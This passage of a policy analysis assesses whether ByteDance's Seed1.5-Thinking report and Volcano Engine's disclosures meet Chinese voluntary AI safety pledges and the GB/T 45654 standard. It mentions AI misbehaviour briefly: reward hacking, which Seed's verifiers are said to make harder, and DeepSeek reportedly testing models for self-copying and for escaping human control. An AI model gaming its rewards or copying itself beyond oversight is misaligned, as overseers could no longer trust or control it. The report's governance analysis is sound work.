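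A result from either organisation would need careful interpretation, because a test through the API measures the model together with any filters around it, and the Doubao app ran a version with extra training for web search. Results for successors such as Doubao 1.6 would be even weaker evidence, because developers change a model's behaviour even between minor versions. Google, for example, measured a 7.0-point reduction in text violations for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and an 8.6-point reduction for the May version.

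Company rankings don't help much either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition of its safety index, and ByteDance is not among them. Its absence is not a bad grade, but it means that readers who rely on the index to compare developers will learn nothing about a company with a large share of the Chinese market.

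## Checking the report against the AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, four months before ByteDance released Seed1.5-Thinking, 17 Chinese companies signed the six voluntary pledges in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The research institute CAICT drafted the pledges, which cover safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. One signatory was a ByteDance company, so the report can be checked against promises made by that company as well as against what competitors chose to publish in their system cards.

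### Who made the promise

The signatory is Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co., Ltd. Neither ByteDance's parent company nor Seed is on the list. Seed's defenders can argue that a cloud company's signature doesn't commit a separate research team, and that Volcano Engine didn't write the paper. There is also a practical difficulty, because AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the research, legal and IT teams it depends on, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

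On the other hand, Commitment I is to manage risk throughout a model's development and deployment, and Commitment III concerns training data. Volcano Engine can't keep either commitment for the Doubao models without Seed, which trains them. If the pledge didn't cover models trained by a sister team, Volcano Engine would have promised very little about its main product.

The most reasonable reading is that Volcano Engine committed to publishing the promised information about every Doubao model it sells, and that Seed's paper is one place to publish it. Seed's researchers did not break a promise of their own by leaving it out. If the information appears nowhere else, Volcano Engine is responsible for the omission.

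### The pledge ByteDance did not sign

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are an international pledge from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, and ByteDance is not among them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. CAICT still counted 20 signatories that September, which matches the original 16 plus these four, so ByteDance had not joined by then.

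The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they measure severe risks and when those risks become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. The Chinese pledge asks companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines". It doesn't ask them to publish those baselines or to hold back a model that exceeds them.

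*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) emphasises how similar the Chinese and Seoul commitments are, including some identical wording. Both promise red-teaming and openness about what models can and can't do. But the paper also notes that the Seoul text is built around red lines, while the Chinese one goes further on the security of data and infrastructure. ByteDance had therefore never promised to publish risk thresholds, and it broke no commitment by publishing none for Seed1.5-Thinking.

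### What the pledge requires a company to publish

Under Commitment II, companies promise to have experts red-team models before each release or update. They also promise to give priority to safety and reliability in understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They don't promise to publish the results, so a company could keep this commitment in full without ever mentioning it.

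In Commitment V, signatories promise to disclose how they govern safety, to provide clear information about a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". The Chinese wording is slightly stronger than the English. In the July 2025 Chinese version, companies promise to "publicly disclose" capabilities, fields of use and limitations, so telling paying customers in private would not be enough.

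| Promise | Seed's report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| II: red-team before release | No evidence, and none required | The promise is to test, not to publish |
| V: disclose safety governance | Not met | No safety team, review process or safeguard described |
| V: state capabilities | Met | Scores on 14 benchmarks, with competitors' results |
| V: state fields of use | Partly met | Shows where the model is strong, not where customers should avoid it |
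| V: state limitations | Partly met | Covers factual recall and harder mathematics, not harmful behaviour |
| V: inform the public of risks | Not met | Names no risk to users or the public |
| VI: share safety research | Partly met | Explains verifiers that make reward hacking harder, but assesses no risks |

The "partly met" verdicts are fairly generous. Seed published the weak scores because it was reporting benchmarks, and a customer choosing a model for a hospital or a bank would learn little from them. The verdict on Commitment VI depends on counting reward-hacking work as safety research.

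The two "not met" verdicts apply only to the report. Commitment V lets a company use other channels, so Volcano Engine could have kept its promise elsewhere.

### Volcano Engine's white paper and service terms

The fullest account of the company's safety work is Volcano Engine's *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper on the security of generative AI. It cites a government policy from August 2025, so it came out months after the model.

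The white paper describes a process that covers much of what the pledge asks for. Volcano Engine says that during pre-training, filters remove prohibited and low-quality material under rules that staff update weekly. Staff run spot checks and targeted attacks on each batch of training and keep the reports. After training, an attack team works with content reviewers to test the model on several banks of questions, and feeds the problems it finds back into training. The model must then pass a final safety scan before launch, and the company releases it gradually.

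Volcano Engine presents safeguards in the training of Seed's models as part of its own safety system, which supports applying the pledge to those models. It also says that it and the customers who build on the Doubao models share responsibility for the models' safety and legal compliance.

But the white paper contains no test results. It doesn't report how many attacks succeeded, what the final scan found or whether a model ever failed it. It also discusses the Doubao models as a group. Most of its technical detail is about protecting customers' data through encryption, isolated computing environments and access controls. The company also lists a certificate for its AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, obtained in February 2025. The certificate shows that an auditor approved the company's procedures two months before the launch, but not how Seed1.5-Thinking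 behaved.

The white paper therefore largely meets the promise to disclose safety governance, though late. It does much less to meet the promise to inform the public of risks. It explains prompt injection, data leaks and harmful output in general terms that could apply to any company's model. According to a notice at the end, the document is a general introduction and guarantees nothing about the products.

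For some details, the white paper refers readers to clause 3.7.3 of the service terms for Ark, Volcano Engine's model platform. Commitment V explicitly accepts service agreements, so a clear warning in those terms would count towards meeting it. The verdicts here don't take the terms into account.

### What Chinese law required, and who sees the results

Volcano Engine says the Doubao models it offers have completed both filings that Chinese law requires, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, every model must file with the internet regulator before it can legally launch in China. ByteDance therefore very probably tested its models before selling them.

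*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the detailed national standard for such tests (GB/T 45654-2025), came out eight days after Seed1.5-Thinking launched. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its drafters worked from a February 2024 technical document, so companies probably faced similar expectations in April 2025.

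The standard lists 31 kinds of risk in generated content. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them and must update the set at least once a month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the listed risks. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. These are meant to catch both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

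The 90% rule applies to the model's original output, before any further processing. A Chinese provider that follows the standard will therefore have a number for the model alone, like the one DeepSeek published for R1. But the public can't learn from a filing whether 9% or 0.1% of the answers failed.

The standard is meant to support filing, and its intended readers include regulators and outside evaluators. Its transparency section requires providers to disclose a service's limitations, a summary of the models it uses, and the personal information it collects. For a service sold through an API, this information must appear in the documentation. Since November 2025, the standard has therefore overlapped with Commitment V on disclosing limitations, but it does not require providers to disclose test results, which stay with the company and the authorities.

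This system may explain why Chinese companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades. It cautioned, however, that its criteria reward self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relies less on self-governance because it already has regulations. This is a fair objection to grading ByteDance by American habits, but it is weaker when the standard is the Chinese pledge, in which Volcano Engine volunteered to inform the public as well as the regulator.

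### "Safety" and "security" are the same word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654 uses "security" in its own English title, while the American translators mostly chose "safety" because the text deals more with accidents than with deliberate attacks. *Anquan* can refer to data encryption, a chatbot's politeness, political censorship or protection against biological weapons.

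The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also covers discrimination, infringement of privacy and harm to people's health, which developers elsewhere would recognise as safety problems. None of the 31 entries is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or about a model escaping human control.

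The China Media Project doubts that the pledge shows Chinese and Western companies agreeing about safety. It points out that 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the Chinese standards. It also describes sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft those standards, that treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Singer reads the promise of red-teaming as an effort to identify severe threats.

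Commitment II fits either reading because it doesn't specify which harms testers should look for. Volcano Engine's white paper gives some support to the China Media Project, stating that the company designed its question banks around the national standard and that its models respond to high-risk questions with "authoritative" wording. These tests may be thorough, but they are not evidence that anyone checked Seed1.5-Thinking for the severe risks that Anthropic and OpenAI measured.

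### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT later asked companies to show how they were carrying out the pledge. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, including how they organise safety teams, set risk limits, red-team models and respond to emergencies. By then, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined the pledge, bringing it to 22 signatories.

CAICT doesn't name the 18 companies in its account, so we don't know whether Volcano Engine was one of them. If all 18 were signatories, only four signatories didn't take part, so Volcano Engine probably did. That would not tell readers much about Seed1.5-Thinking. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the disclosures "relatively generic" and finds little in them about individual companies.

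CnAISDA published an expanded version of the commitments the same month, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. The first five commitments are essentially unchanged. Commitment VI now includes assessing how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations, and a new Commitment VII covers international cooperation. The framework doesn't define the severe risks it refers to. It also can't be used to judge the Seed1.5-Thinking report, which appeared three months earlier, in April.

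People disagree about whether Chinese companies keep such promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from what it called the second round of commitments. A published reply called this misleading, arguing that the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge. The reply is persuasive about DeepSeek's missing signature, but it doesn't show that the disclosures were informative.

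AI Frontiers also wrote that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Volcano Engine signed only the Chinese pledge, so this isn't evidence against it.

Companies may also do more safety testing than they disclose. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (Chow, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. The article relies on one anonymous source, and DeepSeek did not comment. If the article is right, ByteDance could also have run tests without publishing them. But private tests can't fulfil Commitment V, which is a promise to inform the public.

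### ByteDance's practice since

There is no clear sign that ByteDance began to publish safety results routinely. Its 2025 paper on the image model Seed1.5-VL was another technical report. The abstract of the Seed2.0 model card doesn't make clear whether the full card includes such results, although readers would expect a model card to include them. The release of Seed2.1, the newest generation, doesn't settle the question either.

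CAICT's own tests don't fill the gap. In July 2025, CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but none from ByteDance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

ByteDance has changed its organisation more visibly. *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (TechNode, August 2026) describes a new top-level unit with the same rank as Seed. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The unit grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data, although its name sounds like a response to Commitment I, which calls for specialised safety teams. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* translates the name as "AI data and security", which may be closer to what the unit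 does.

The model safety and alignment department that Seed set up in October 2026 looks more relevant, because it belongs to the team that trains the models. It could give Seed the staff to produce a proper safety section or system card, but it came 18 months too late to affect the Seed1.5-Thinking report.
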